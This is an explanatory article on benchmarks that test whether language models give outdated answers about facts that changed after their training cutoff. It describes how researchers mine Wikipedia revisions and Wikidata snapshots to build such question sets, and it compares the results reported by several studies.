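# Benchmarks of facts that changed after a language model's training cutoff

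## What is a stale answer, and what do these benchmarks test?

A large language model learns from text that ends at some date. After that date, companies replace their chief executives, footballers change clubs, and governments fall. A stale answer is one that was right when people wrote the model's training text but is wrong now. Since about 2021, researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) around facts that change over time. Most of these benchmarks rely on records of what changed and when, mainly the edit history of Wikipedia and the versions of its companion database, Wikidata.

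### How a model holds facts, and why it falls behind

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to make the model better at predicting the next word of its training text. The fact that Paris is the capital of France appears in that text in many forms, so a trained model is likely to continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris." *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) describes a test of this knowledge in which a model was trained further to answer questions without an article or other source. The paper named this task closed-book question answering. Correct answers must come from the model's weights or from a good guess. Larger models tend to do better. In *NanoKnow* (2026), closed-book accuracy rose with model size on two standard question sets.

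Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, give evidence that a model's weights do not work like a database with one entry per fact. They followed 230 simple facts, such as capitals, official languages and company headquarters, through 105 saved stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an openly published model. They asked for each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If one entry served every format, a fact the model could already give in one format should also be available in another as soon as the model could handle that second format. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, it was not. In other models, they found small sets of components whose removal impaired the model's recall of a fact in one format but barely affected it in the others. Saying that a model "knows" an answer, whether old or new,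 therefore means that it produces that answer when asked in a particular way.

After training ends, a model's weights stay the same until the developer trains it again. The training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, little or none of the training text was written. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, which was released on June 9, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model was released on September 3. Both models were therefore released at least four months after their cutoffs, and the gap grows for as long as people use them. Anthropic has promised not to retire Claude Fable 5 before June 2027, more than sixteen months after its cutoff.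 A model's effective cutoff for a given subject may also be earlier than the stated date.

Developers can add individual missing facts to a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted an example on his weblog from Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5. The passage says that Anthropic suspended two of its models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and that Claude knows of this "only from this notice". Nobody can write such a notice for every fact that changes. *WikiFactDiff* (2024) collected 327,000 updates by comparing two versions of Wikidata a little over two years apart.

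### The records that date a change

To test a model on a changed fact, a researcher has to know what changed and when. Wikipedia keeps a suitable record. Each time an editor saves a page, the site stores a new revision with its date and time. Older revisions stay open to readers, so anyone can still read a footballer's article as it stood three years ago.

Wikidata, which volunteers also edit, stores facts in a form that a program can compare. Its basic unit is the triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Lionel Messi, member of sports team, Inter Miami). Editors can add qualifiers to a triple, such as a start time and an end time. The start time is when the fact became true, which may be years before the revision date, when an editor entered it. Much of the difficulty in building these benchmarks comes from that difference.

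Both projects also publish snapshots, or dumps, which are complete copies of their contents from a single date. Comparing an earlier snapshot with a later one produces a long list of differences, some of which reflect real changes in the world.

### One question, two answers

A benchmark item for a changed fact consists of a question, an old answer, a new answer and the date of the change. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of Lionel Messi, who left the French club Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami in the summer of 2023. The question is "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?" The old answer is Paris Saint-Germain and the new answer is Inter Miami. The item also lists other forms of the new club's name that count as correct, such as "Club Internacional de Fútbol Miami".

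This item tests for a stale answer only if the model's training cutoff came before the transfer. Vicuna-v1.5-7B, a small open model, has a cutoff of September 2022, so its training text should contain nothing about the transfer. GPT-6 Astra has a cutoff almost three years after the transfer, so for that model this is an ordinary question about a well-known footballer. As cutoffs move later, items stop testing for stale answers, and each generation of models needs new ones.

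Suppose someone puts the question, after the transfer, to a model with a 2022 cutoff and no access to search. Four things can happen:

- The model answers Inter Miami. This is the current answer, and in this situation it is probably a guess, or a sign that some later text got into the training data.
- It answers Paris Saint-Germain, the stale answer.
- It names a club that was never right, say Real Madrid. This is an ordinary mistake.
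- It declines to answer, or warns that Messi may have moved since its training ended.

The multiple-choice version of the test by Wu and colleagues has one option for each outcome: the right answer, the outdated one, a random answer borrowed from another item, and "Unknown". The random option can be a weakness. In the question about Messi's football team, it is "Prime Minister of Romania", which a model is very unlikely to pick. The format therefore leaves little room for an ordinary mistake, such as choosing an unrelated club, whereas an open question lets the model name any club.

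The second and third outcomes are both wrong, but they have different causes and remedies. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked who runs a company. If the model names the former chief executive, it has reproduced something that used to be true, whereas if it makes up a name, it has fabricated an answer. More training on old text might stop the model from making up a name, but it could only reinforce the outdated one. The stale answer is arguably more likely to mislead a user, because a model can state it as fluently and confidently as a correct one, and anyone who checks it against an old article will find it confirmed.

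These categories can overlap. "Paris Saint-Germain, though he may have moved since" is both a stale answer and an expression of doubt. Messi played for Barcelona until 2021, so if a model with a 2022 cutoff answers "Barcelona", its answer was already out of date at the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues put such answers in a separate category from those that were still correct at the cutoff. This seems right, because the cutoff explains why a model would answer "Paris Saint-Germain" but not why it would answer "Barcelona".

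### Changed, unchanged and new facts

A low score on changed facts doesn't by itself show why a model got them wrong. A model may miss Messi's new club because he moved after the cutoff, or because it learned little about football. Benchmarks therefore include other facts for comparison.

*EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) sorts facts using three snapshots, from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024. The middle date stands in for the models' cutoff. The benchmark has 3,819 questions about facts that stayed the same throughout, 3,491 about facts whose answer changed, and 2,954 about facts that first appeared after January 2024.

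Questions about unchanged facts test whether a model has this kind of information and can give it in the test's format. Questions about changed facts test whether it gives the current answer and, if the scoring allows for it, how often it gives the old one. A new fact, such as the winner of an election held after the cutoff, has no earlier answer that could go stale, so questions about new facts test how a model behaves when it lacks the information.

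*When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) makes a similar comparison but leaves out new facts, using changes dated to 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct closed-book answers in each study. The studies used different questions and scoring, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Model | Unchanged | Changed | New | Study |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6 | 7.0 | 10.8 | Tang and colleagues |
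| Mistral-7B | 29.8 | 5.8 | 10.0 | Tang and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.0 | 6.4 | – | Wallat and colleagues |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.9 | 9.7 | – | Wallat and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.0 | 11.5 | – | Wallat and colleagues |

In every row, accuracy is much lower on changed facts than on unchanged ones. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which beats the much smaller Gemma-3-4B on both kinds of fact, loses most of its accuracy when the answer has changed. Wallat and colleagues suspect that the remaining correct answers on changed facts come from lucky guesses and from news that was out before the change took effect, such as the announcement of a future appointment.

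Tang and colleagues also scored the changed facts a second time, accepting the outdated answer as well as the latest one, which shows how much of the drop consists of stale answers. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 7.0% to 24.6%, so it gave the stale answer to more than one question in six, about two and a half times as often as it gave the current answer. It gave neither answer to the remaining three quarters. This fits with its results on the unchanged facts, more than two thirds of which it also missed. A model can give a stale answer only if it learned the old fact, and a small model stores comparatively few facts.

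These groups can include facts that do not belong in them. *EvoWiki*'s rule for changed facts also admits some that changed between September 2021 and January 2024, which a model could have learned before its training cutoff. An entry that is new to Wikidata may also describe something old. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reduce it by requiring that the fact appear in the latest version of the Wikipedia page but not in the earlier one.

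Wallat and colleagues also object to the unchanged group because it contains many facts that could easily have changed but didn't, such as the team of a player who stayed put. Their own unchanged group uses 18 relations that never or rarely change, such as place of birth and native language. Their changed group has 2,380 facts across 27 relations that do change, such as team membership and public office. This suits their aim of learning whether models use the difference between facts that can change and facts that cannot. The group they object to seems better for measuring how the change itself affects accuracy. When Messi's club is compared with the club of a player who never moved, only the transfer differs, whereas comparing it with Messi's birthplace also changes the kind of question.

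### Where the idea came from

Question-answering benchmarks used to treat their answers as permanent. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) had annotators check four existing sets of questions and found that up to 30% of the questions in a set had answers that change over time. Crowdworkers then wrote timelines for a large share of these questions, giving the current answer, the previous one, and the dates each began and ended. Many of the previous answers had lasted only about a year.

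Zhang and Choi used the timelines to find the answers that were correct in February 2021, then divided the questions into 209 whose answer had changed after 2018 and 267 whose answer had not. They chose 2018 because the questions used to train their systems dated from that year, and because the text used to train their closed-book model ended soon after, in February 2019. That model correctly answered 28.8% of the questions whose answer had not changed and 5.3% of those whose answer had.

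Zhang and Choi also tested a system that searched a copy of Wikipedia and answered from the passages it found. When they replaced a copy from December 2018 with one from February 2021, accuracy on changed questions rose from 7.2% to 11.5%. Accuracy on unchanged questions was 26.6%, so a gap of 15 points remained even with the newer copy. Further training on newer answers raised accuracy on changed questions to 17.2%. These results contradicted many researchers' assumption that updating the documents would be enough to keep such a system current. The systems were small by present standards and predate the chat assistants that now search the web, so the figures don't describe current ones.

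Later benchmarks still divided facts into changed and unchanged, but found them differently. People had written every timeline in *SituatedQA* by hand, and such timelines soon need revising. *TemporalWiki* (2022) instead sorted facts with a program that compares dated snapshots.

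## How are changed facts found in the revision history of Wikipedia articles?

The basic method is to compare two dated versions of an article and look for statements that differ. Differences are easy to find, but most don't reflect a change in the world. Ehrlich, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), who built a system for tracing how scientific articles develop, report in *WikiSTAR* that Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence alone has more than 18,000 section edits. Rephrasing, formatting and other routine edits far outnumber those that change the scientific content.

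### From two revisions to one question

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke's *TACTICAL* (2025), a dataset of revision pairs, includes, for example, two revisions of the article on Steve Mandanda, a French goalkeeper. On 27 January 2022, the opening sentence described him as captain of the club Marseille and a member of France's national team. By 21 December 2023, it gave his date of birth, named his club as Rennes, and mentioned neither the captaincy nor the national team.

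A program first compares the two versions of an article, lining up the sentences that match and listing the rest. This gets harder as the article develops, because editors rename, split and merge its sections, and Wikipedia stores each revision as one text with nothing to link a section to its earlier form. To find that earlier form, Ehrlich and colleagues search backward through the revisions for the most recent section with a similar enough title or content.

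The next step is to discard edits that don't change a fact. Mandanda's date of birth was added to the sentence, but it was already true before the edit. Some benchmark builders do this with a simple rule. *DocMEdit* (2025), which compares article introductions from November 2023 and November 2024, keeps an edit only if it adds at least one entity, such as a person or a place. This rule would keep the addition of "Rennes" and discard most rewording.

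The remaining old statements have to be paired with new ones. "Marseille" and "Rennes" fill the same place in the sentence, so they are a pair. The national team has no counterpart in the later version. Mandanda may have retired from international football, or an editor may have shortened the sentence, but in either case there is no new answer to store.

The builder can now write a question, such as "Which club does Steve Mandanda play for?", and store Marseille as the old answer and Rennes as the new one, with the dates of both revisions. Those dates narrow the transfer only to a period of almost 23 months, which is too vague for testing a model whose cutoff falls inside that period. Revisions closer together date a change more precisely. Lin, Li and Ng (2025), in *DynaQuest*, compared the 1 and 15 September 2024 versions of the article on France and found that Michel Barnier had replaced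 Gabriel Attal as prime minister. President Macron had appointed Barnier on 5 September.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and found 3.7 million pairs of edited sentences. Simple rules removed about three quarters of these, including changes of pronoun, one-letter spelling corrections, common substitutions such as "United States" for "USA", and edits that only added or only deleted text. A small language model, trained on human-labelled examples, then rejected 86% of the remainder. A larger model wrote and reviewed questions about the rest, which resulted in 101,253 questions and answers, or fewer than three for every hundred pairs of edited sentences.

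### VitaminC and the definition of a factual edit

Researchers used Wikipedia revisions to study fact-checking before anyone used them to test a model's memory. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) studied whether a program that checks claims against evidence would change its verdict when the evidence changed. For their dataset, VitaminC, they collected about 200 million revisions of English Wikipedia articles, starting from the 5,000 most viewed, and stored every modified sentence before and after the edit. A classifier selected the sentences most likely to contain a factual change. Annotators examined 304,671 of these and judged that 107,056, or 35%, did contain one. The share among all edits is presumably lower, because the classifier had already filtered them.

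Schuster and colleagues counted an edit as factual if someone could write a claim that one version of the sentence supports and the other does not. Annotators then wrote two opposing claims for each edit where they could. For example, when an editor changed the figure for total sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, one claim put sales below 5 million and the other put them above. A program trained on an older fact-checking dataset changed its verdict in only 56% of such cases when it received the other version of the evidence. Adding the researchers' own dataset, VitaminC, to its training raised this to 86%. The program received the evidence with each claim, so the test measured how well it used that evidence and depended little on facts it had memorized.

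This definition suits fact-checking, but it is too broad for finding changed facts. For example, one of VitaminC's factual edits replaced a statement that spayed animals tend to gain weight with one calling this a superstition. The edit counts as factual because the two sentences contradict each other, but the effect of spaying on weight had not changed. The earlier sentence was either always wrong or is still right, so a model that repeats it is not giving a stale answer.

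Schuster and colleagues also trained programs to separate factual edits from other edits. They scored the programs by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged edits that are factual with the share of factual edits that are flagged. The best program reached 0.83, while one that looked only at how much text had changed reached 0.64. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes a fact, because an editor can change a fact by altering a single digit or rewrite a whole paragraph without changing any facts.

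### TemporalWiki

*TemporalWiki* used a program instead of annotators to compare two monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. The program keeps the full text of articles that appear only in the later snapshot. For other articles, it compares the two versions paragraph by paragraph and keeps the sentences that don't match the earlier version. For August and September 2021, this produced 347 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 306,000 articles, compared with 4.6 billion tokens in the full snapshot.

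Some of this text records the kind of change a benchmark needs. Between the November and December 2021 versions, the article on LifeBank, a Philippine microfinance institution, changed its branch count from 520 "as of September 2021" to 536 in December, with both figures dated in the text. But the program keeps only the later wording, because it was meant to supply new training text so that developers could update a model each month without retraining it on all of Wikipedia.

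The test questions came from Wikidata. A second program compared two Wikidata snapshots and labelled a triple "unchanged" if it appeared in both and "changed" if it appeared only in the later one. It then kept a changed triple only if the subject's article had new text and the object's name appeared in that article. This reduced the changed triples for August to September 2021 from 1,209,272 to 2,329, and further rules, such as a five-word limit for the object, reduced them to 1,776. The "changed" group mixes replaced facts with newly added ones and does not include the old answers, so it cannot be used to measure how often a model gives an outdated answer.

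The experiments used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. In the first month, training on the changed text alone reduced the perplexity of changed facts from 365 to 284, while training on the entire new snapshot reduced it only to 360. However, training on the changed text alone also raised the perplexity of unchanged facts from 386 to 409. Other training methods, designed to limit forgetting, avoided much of this increase.

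Like *EvoWiki*, *TemporalWiki* warns that an edit may record an old fact for the first time rather than a change in the world. The filters do not solve this problem, because they check that Wikidata and Wikipedia agree, and both can record an old fact late.

### EvolvingQA

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) introduced EvolvingQA in *Carpe Diem*. It turned edits into ordinary questions, each stored with its old and new answers. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from February to August 2023, which gave six sets of differences. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received the old and new wording of a passage, along with lists of the names, numbers and dates in each version. It first classified whether the passage contained a factual update. If so, it wrote one short question and chose an old and a new answer from the lists.

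The finished benchmark has 23,283 edited items, each with an outdated and an updated answer, and 198,109 items on new information. Another 49,504 items come from passages that stayed the same for the whole period, and this same set is used as a comparison every month. More than two thirds of the edited items come from March and August. August has five times as many as July, and real-world events seem unlikely to explain the difference.

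GPT-3.5 also carried out the quality checks. One check removed items whose two answers meant the same thing, such as "28" and "Twenty-Eight". In another, the model was given a passage, a question and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was right. This caught a question that the passage did not support, about which commuter rail system had been removed from a list in April 2023. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model checking its own work may miss some of its errors.

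Neither check tests whether anything happened in the world. The instructions to GPT-3.5 included one worked example of a factual update, from the article on Alaska. In February 2023 the article said Alaska would be the 16th largest country in the world if it were independent, and in March it said 17th. Land areas rarely change within a month, so the example of what to look for was almost certainly a correction. Kim and colleagues include corrections on purpose, because a model may have learned the error and should unlearn it. That makes sense for studying how to update a model, but it is a flaw for a study of stale answers, since "16th" was probably never right.

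Ouyang and colleagues later reported that EvolvingQA's method identifies factual changes with an accuracy of 20.85%, against 96.8% for their own trained filter. This comparison is too harsh on EvolvingQA. About a fifth of the sentence pairs they had labelled contained a factual change, and the scores they report for EvolvingQA are exactly what a program would get by labelling every pair a factual change. The scores therefore describe the raw differences, before GPT-3.5 had rejected any, and don't measure how many false changes remained after its checks.

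Kim and colleagues used the benchmark to study continued training, in which a finished model learns from additional text. They used T5-large, an old, small model with 737 million parameters. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a Vietnamese benchmark of changed facts, points out that they did not test models that people were using. They first trained T5-large on all of Wikipedia as of February 2023, then on each month's changed articles in turn. Before each test, they also trained it to answer questions, using 80,000 items about unchanged passages. The table shows the percentage of closed-book answers that exactly matched the stored answer in August, after the last update. K-Adapter and LoRA train a small set of added parameters and leave some or all of the original ones fixed.

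| Training after February 2023 | Unchanged | New | Edited: old answer | Edited: new answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 5.17 | 4.03 | 2.65 | 2.33 |
| All parameters | 3.11 | 3.43 | 2.10 | 2.05 |
| K-Adapter | 4.45 | 4.25 | 2.58 | 2.70 |
| LoRA | 4.37 | 4.13 | 2.55 | 2.54 |

Six months of updates barely changed the results on edited facts. The model rarely gave either the old or the new answer, and gave each about equally often. When the answer was a number or a date, accuracy was close to zero in every month. Kim and colleagues conclude that language models have particular trouble updating such facts. They also found that edited passages changed the model's parameters much less than new passages did. They explain that an edited passage looks so much like the old one that the model treats it as familiar.

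The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for stale answers in particular is thin. Before any updates, T5-large answered only about 5% of the questions on unchanged facts, so it had learned few old answers that could go stale. When Kim and colleagues tested a choice between the old and the new answer, the model that had seen only the February snapshot preferred the old one just 53% of the time in the March test. A model that remembered February's articles well should have chosen it far more often. The near-zero scores on numbers may also mean that T5-large never stored many exact figures. A much larger model might not have the same trouble.

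### Starting from a known change: CHEW and TACTICAL

Another method is to start with facts that have probably changed and look for revisions that show the change. In *CHEW*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024) began with an existing set of questions whose answers vary over time, drawn from lists and tables in Wikipedia. When a table gave different answers for two dates, they searched for revisions of the article that reflected the difference. Their program kept a pair of revisions if the texts were similar enough to suggest that little else had changed. One such pair shows the footballer Andrés Iniesta at Barcelona in January 2017 and later at the Japanese club Vissel Kobe.

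The dataset also needs pairs without a real change, so that a classifier can learn the difference. *CHEW* takes these from periods of heavy editing, choosing pairs whose defining sentences are nearly identical. In one pair, an editor had only added the exact day a 1952 hearing aid went on sale. *TACTICAL* instead takes its unchanged pairs from quiet periods, because it treats a burst of edits as a sign that something may have happened.

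*TACTICAL* also has stricter rules for what counts as a real change. The table's answer must differ between two consecutive years, and a language model must find each answer in the matching revision. The earlier revision must contain no sign of the new answer, and a second language model must confirm that the change is meaningful. This left 2,327 changed pairs and 8,278 unchanged pairs. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke inspected samples of 100 and found that the label was right for 89% of the changed pairs and 99% of the unchanged ones.

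They divided the changed pairs into 773 "atomic" pairs, with a single change, and 1,554 with several. They classed a pair as atomic if the later revision had at most three more sentences than the earlier one. This crude rule agreed with human judgment in over 90% of the cases they checked, though a single sentence can contain several changes, as Mandanda's did.

Classifiers do well on *CHEW* when the test resembles the training data. The best models reached an F1 of 0.93 after training on a random selection of pairs, but only 0.78 when no article could appear in both training and test. The best score was 0.65 when the training pairs came from earlier years than the test pairs, and 0.69 when they came from later years. Part of this drop may come from the mix of pairs, since 58% of the training pairs but only 16% of the test pairs had no change in the version that trains on earlier years. Classifiers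 trained on *TACTICAL* also tended to do worse when a date separated training from test. The lower scores are the relevant ones for a benchmark that must keep finding new changes.

Both papers also tested models' recall of how a subject changed. For *CHEW*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke gave four open models an earlier revision and asked about the article's content at a later date. They scored each response by its closest match to the later revision. The models struggled to produce accurate timelines overall, but Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B often reproduced text from the later revision word for word. These matches may overstate recall because the method had selected revisions for their similarity, and a model may have matched perfectly by copying an unchanged sentence from the earlier revision.

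The test in *TACTICAL* is harder to pass by copying. The model must judge whether a statement is true, such as that the Filipina actress Karla Estrada played a certain role in 2001. In the false statements, the year is off by one, five or ten. With the year off by one and no examples in the prompt, scores for ten people, teams and events ranged from 0.32 to 0.45. Scores were no better for subjects with tens of millions of page views than for obscure ones. If half the statements are true, a model that always answers "true" would score 0.33 on the measure that Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke describe, so these small models could have been accepting almost any year. Adding three dated facts and two earlier pairs of revisions to the prompt raised all ten scores, in the best case from 0.33 to 0.62. Adding only the revision pairs usually led to lower scores than giving no examples.

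### What article text offers, and what it costs

Article text can give the reason for a change, while a triple holds only the new value. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke give the example of someone whose citizenship changes from one country to another. The person may have applied for a new passport, or may have discovered that they were born in the second country, in which case their recorded birthplace is also wrong. The text also helps people audit a benchmark. Ouyang and colleagues store the old and new sentences with every question, so a reader can see where each answer came from.

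These benchmarks cover many subjects, but unevenly. Ouyang and colleagues drew on almost every article in English Wikipedia, and of their 96,124 distinct questions, 31% concern sports and 24% finance. *FRUIT* (2021), a study of how to update articles automatically, found that about half of all updates concerned culture or places, and few concerned science or history. A benchmark made from recent edits therefore has many questions about sports and few about science. This may be reasonable, since footballers change clubs more often than chemical facts change, but a high rate of stale answers on such a benchmark is weak evidence about a model's answers in chemistry.

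Questions written by a language model sound natural but can give away the answer. One of EvolvingQA's new items asks at which railway station in the Japanese city of Niimi three lines meet, and the answer is Niimi Station. Another asks who proposed to abolish France's television licence fee "if re-elected as president in 2022". A model can work out that this was Emmanuel Macron, and the event was already old when the item entered the set for March 2023. Newer models seem to write better questions. Human reviewers judged 98.4% of 500 questions in *HoH* clear and complete, and 99.2% of the answers accurate.

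Ambiguous edits are the harder problem. When Ehrlich and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, sort edits to scientific articles by type, it scored an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.91 for people. It did worst at identifying changes in an article's scientific narrative, the category on which people also disagreed most.

Some benchmarks compare only infoboxes, the summary tables at the side of many articles. *DailyQA* (2025) does this with each day's revisions, and Lin and colleagues' *DynaQuest* with versions about two weeks apart. An infobox has a labelled entry for each fact, which makes it easy to match old values to new ones and let Lin and colleagues write their questions from fixed templates. They still had to remove edits that didn't change the fact, such as a switch from "United States" to "U.S.". An infobox also leaves out the surrounding sentences, which might have explained the change.

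Even a clean difference between two versions of an article shows only that an editor changed the page. For some items, outside records can show whether the event took place. The article on the ice hockey player Jordan Harris named his team as the Columbus Blue Jackets in August 2024 and the Boston Bruins in July 2025. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, confirmed both moves from official transaction notices. There are no such notices for checking changes to an article on spaying or on the size of Alaska.

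## How are changed facts found in Wikidata?

Wikidata stores facts as separate triples, so a program can look for changes without having to interpret edited sentences. It can subtract an older snapshot from a newer one, which finds the facts that editors entered between the two snapshots, regardless of when those facts became true. It can also use the start dates that editors attach to facts to select those that became true after a model's cutoff.

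Both methods depend on how editors record a change. When a footballer changes clubs, an editor will usually keep his old club in the entry, give it an end time and add the new club. Editors can also rank facts as preferred, normal or deprecated. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) explains that ranks let Wikidata keep facts that are no longer valid and mark the preferred one among several. Messi's entry can therefore list Paris Saint-Germain in snapshots from both 2022 and 2024. Subtracting the 2022 snapshot from the 2024 one shows that Inter Miami was added, but not that Paris Saint-Germain is out of date.

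### Subtracting one snapshot from another

*LiveSearchBench* (2025) gives formulas for the subtraction. G₀ is the set of triples in the older snapshot and G₁ the set in the newer one, while s, r and o stand for subject, relation and object:

- Added triples: Δ⁺ = { t ∈ G₁ \ G₀ }
- Updated triples: Δ° = { (s, r, o₁) ∈ G₀, (s, r, o₂) ∈ G₁ : o₁ ≠ o₂ }

The added triples are those in the newer snapshot but not in the older one. The formula for updated triples matches those with the same subject and relation but a different object. It is meant to catch cases where the recorded objects changed, but it also matches some where they didn't. For example, a player who stays in one club and one national team throughout satisfies it, because his club in the older snapshot and his national team in the newer one are different objects of the same relation. The program's published outline avoids this by taking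 only the triples that are missing from the older snapshot. But like *TemporalWiki*, it then has no old answers, so it can't count stale ones.

The program then applies three filters. The first drops relations that make poor questions, such as links to images and official websites. The second drops entries with incomplete labels or ambiguous names, and the third drops deprecated facts, contradictory facts and near-duplicates. The program then queries the newer snapshot and keeps only questions with exactly one possible answer. This guards against ambiguity, but it could also exclude real changes. For example, a query for Messi's teams might return several clubs and Argentina, unless an editor has marked the current club as preferred or the query also filters by date.

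The questions have three levels of difficulty:

- Level 1 uses a single triple, as in the question of which country will host the 2026 edition of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The answer is Brazil.
- Level 2 combines conditions until only one answer fits, such as the footballer who has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr.
- Level 3 makes a condition vaguer, replacing Al Nassr with "a Saudi Arabian club", and adds a further condition so that only one answer remains.

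The harder levels test reasoning, but they are less suited to measuring a model's knowledge of recent facts. A model whose training data didn't include Cristiano Ronaldo's move to Al Nassr could still guess his name from his earlier clubs, Real Madrid and Juventus.

*LiveSearchBench* compares two sets of 300 questions. One comes from changes between September and December 2021, which the models' training text probably covers, and the other from changes between May and August 2025, after their cutoffs. For the two smallest models, average accuracy was 28.8% on the 2021 set and 12.2% on the 2025 set. These averages combine answers from memory with answers from several methods that let the model search. The table shows the percentage correct separately for direct answers and for answers given with retrieved passages.

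| Model | Direct, 2021 | Direct, 2025 | With passages, 2021 | With passages, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.0 | 3.3 | 26.7 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.7 | 2.8 | 36.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 6.1 | 40.3 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.9 | 7.0 | 52.8 | 26.6 |

Accuracy fell most steeply for direct answers, as expected if the models had never read the 2025 facts. But it also fell by about half with retrieved passages, which should have closed much of the gap if the cutoff were the only difficulty. *LiveSearchBench* acknowledges that the 2025 questions may happen to be harder, and suggests that many concern rare or newly created entries that search indexes cover poorly. Both problems could also lower the direct scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff.

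Comparing two snapshots of Wikidata shows only that an entry changed sometime between them. WiDiff, the tool that Cortés and colleagues built, instead compares every revision of an entry with the one before, which gives the exact time of each edit. It also records when an editor adds a qualifier, so a benchmark builder could look for when an end time was added to an old fact. Wikidata receives 300 to 1,100 edits a minute. Cortés and colleagues note that, besides real changes in the facts, these include corrections, vandalism and disputes over how to represent a fact. A complete edit history makes such edits easier to trace.

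### Selecting by start date

Wu and colleagues built AntiLeakBench to ensure that models had not already seen the facts in their test. They needed only one Wikidata snapshot, from August 2024. For a model with a cutoff of September 2022, their rule works on Messi as follows:

1. Group all the facts that have Messi as subject and "member of sports team" as relation.
2. Sort the group by start time, which puts Barcelona before Paris Saint-Germain (2021) and Inter Miami (2023).
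3. Look for a new object after the cutoff. Inter Miami qualifies, and Paris Saint-Germain becomes the old answer.
4. Check that the new object differs from the old one.

The last step excludes players who leave a club after the cutoff and later return to it. Their latest start date at the club would be after the cutoff, but a model could give the right answer without any new information.

The rule, read literally, also assumes that each object replaces the previous one, which is often false. Ronaldo, for example, has played for Portugal throughout his moves between clubs. If a player was first called up to a national team after the cutoff, the rule would treat the national team as a replacement for his club, and the benchmark would store the club as an outdated answer even though he still played there. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) avoids this kind of error by using only relations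 that have one value at a time, but this excludes offices with several holders.

Start dates in Wikidata let benchmark builders place each change within a short period. Wu and colleagues wrote 1,090 single-fact questions about changes in 2022, divided into two-month intervals, and 819 about changes from May 2023 to August 2024, divided into three-month intervals. The multiple-choice questions let them track how often models chose outdated answers over time. Mistral-Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated ones rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Its accuracy was this high because every question came with a Wikipedia article containing the new answer.

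*AKEW* (2024) had already used start and end times in a Wikidata snapshot from September 2023 to find facts that changed after April 2021.

### Where the two methods disagree

The table shows how subtraction and start dates would treat five kinds of event, assuming that the edit falls between the two snapshots.

| What happened | Subtraction | Start dates |
|---|---|---|
| A player changed clubs, and an editor entered the new club with its start date | Finds it | Finds it |
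| An editor entered a centuries-old fact for the first time | Counts it as new | Leaves it out |
| An editor corrected a mistake | Counts it as a change | Usually leaves it out |
| A company moved, and an editor replaced its headquarters without giving a date | Finds it | Misses it |
| A company moved, and nobody edited its entry | Misses it | Misses it |

The choice between the methods therefore depends on how common these cases are. Much of editors' work is filling gaps rather than recording events as they happen, which makes subtraction work less well. According to *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey of how complete such databases are, Wikidata grew from 20 million statements in 2015 to 1.2 billion in 2023. Far more of that increase must come from older facts than from events in those eight years.

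Editors also reorganize facts that haven't changed. *MQuAKE* (2023) compared Wikidata snapshots from April 2021 and April 2023 and found that most differences came from changes in classification. The *Encyclopédie*, for example, had changed from an "encyclopedia" to a "written work", though "encyclopedia" was still correct. *MQuAKE* therefore used only six hand-picked relations, such as head of government, in which a difference was likely to reflect a real event. This makes comparing snapshots much safer, but the resulting benchmark covers few kinds of fact.

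### WikiBigEdit: half a million differences

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built the WikiBigEdit benchmark by comparing successive Wikidata snapshots from February to July 2024. The eight intervals between snapshots yielded 506,035 questions, ranging from about 27,000 in the first interval to 122,000 in the fifth.

Their program removed circular facts, names in non-Roman characters, phrases of more than five words, and subject-relation pairs with several objects. GPT-3.5 wrote a question for each remaining triple, and a final filter checked that the question included the subject and relation without giving away the answer. None of these steps established when a fact became true.

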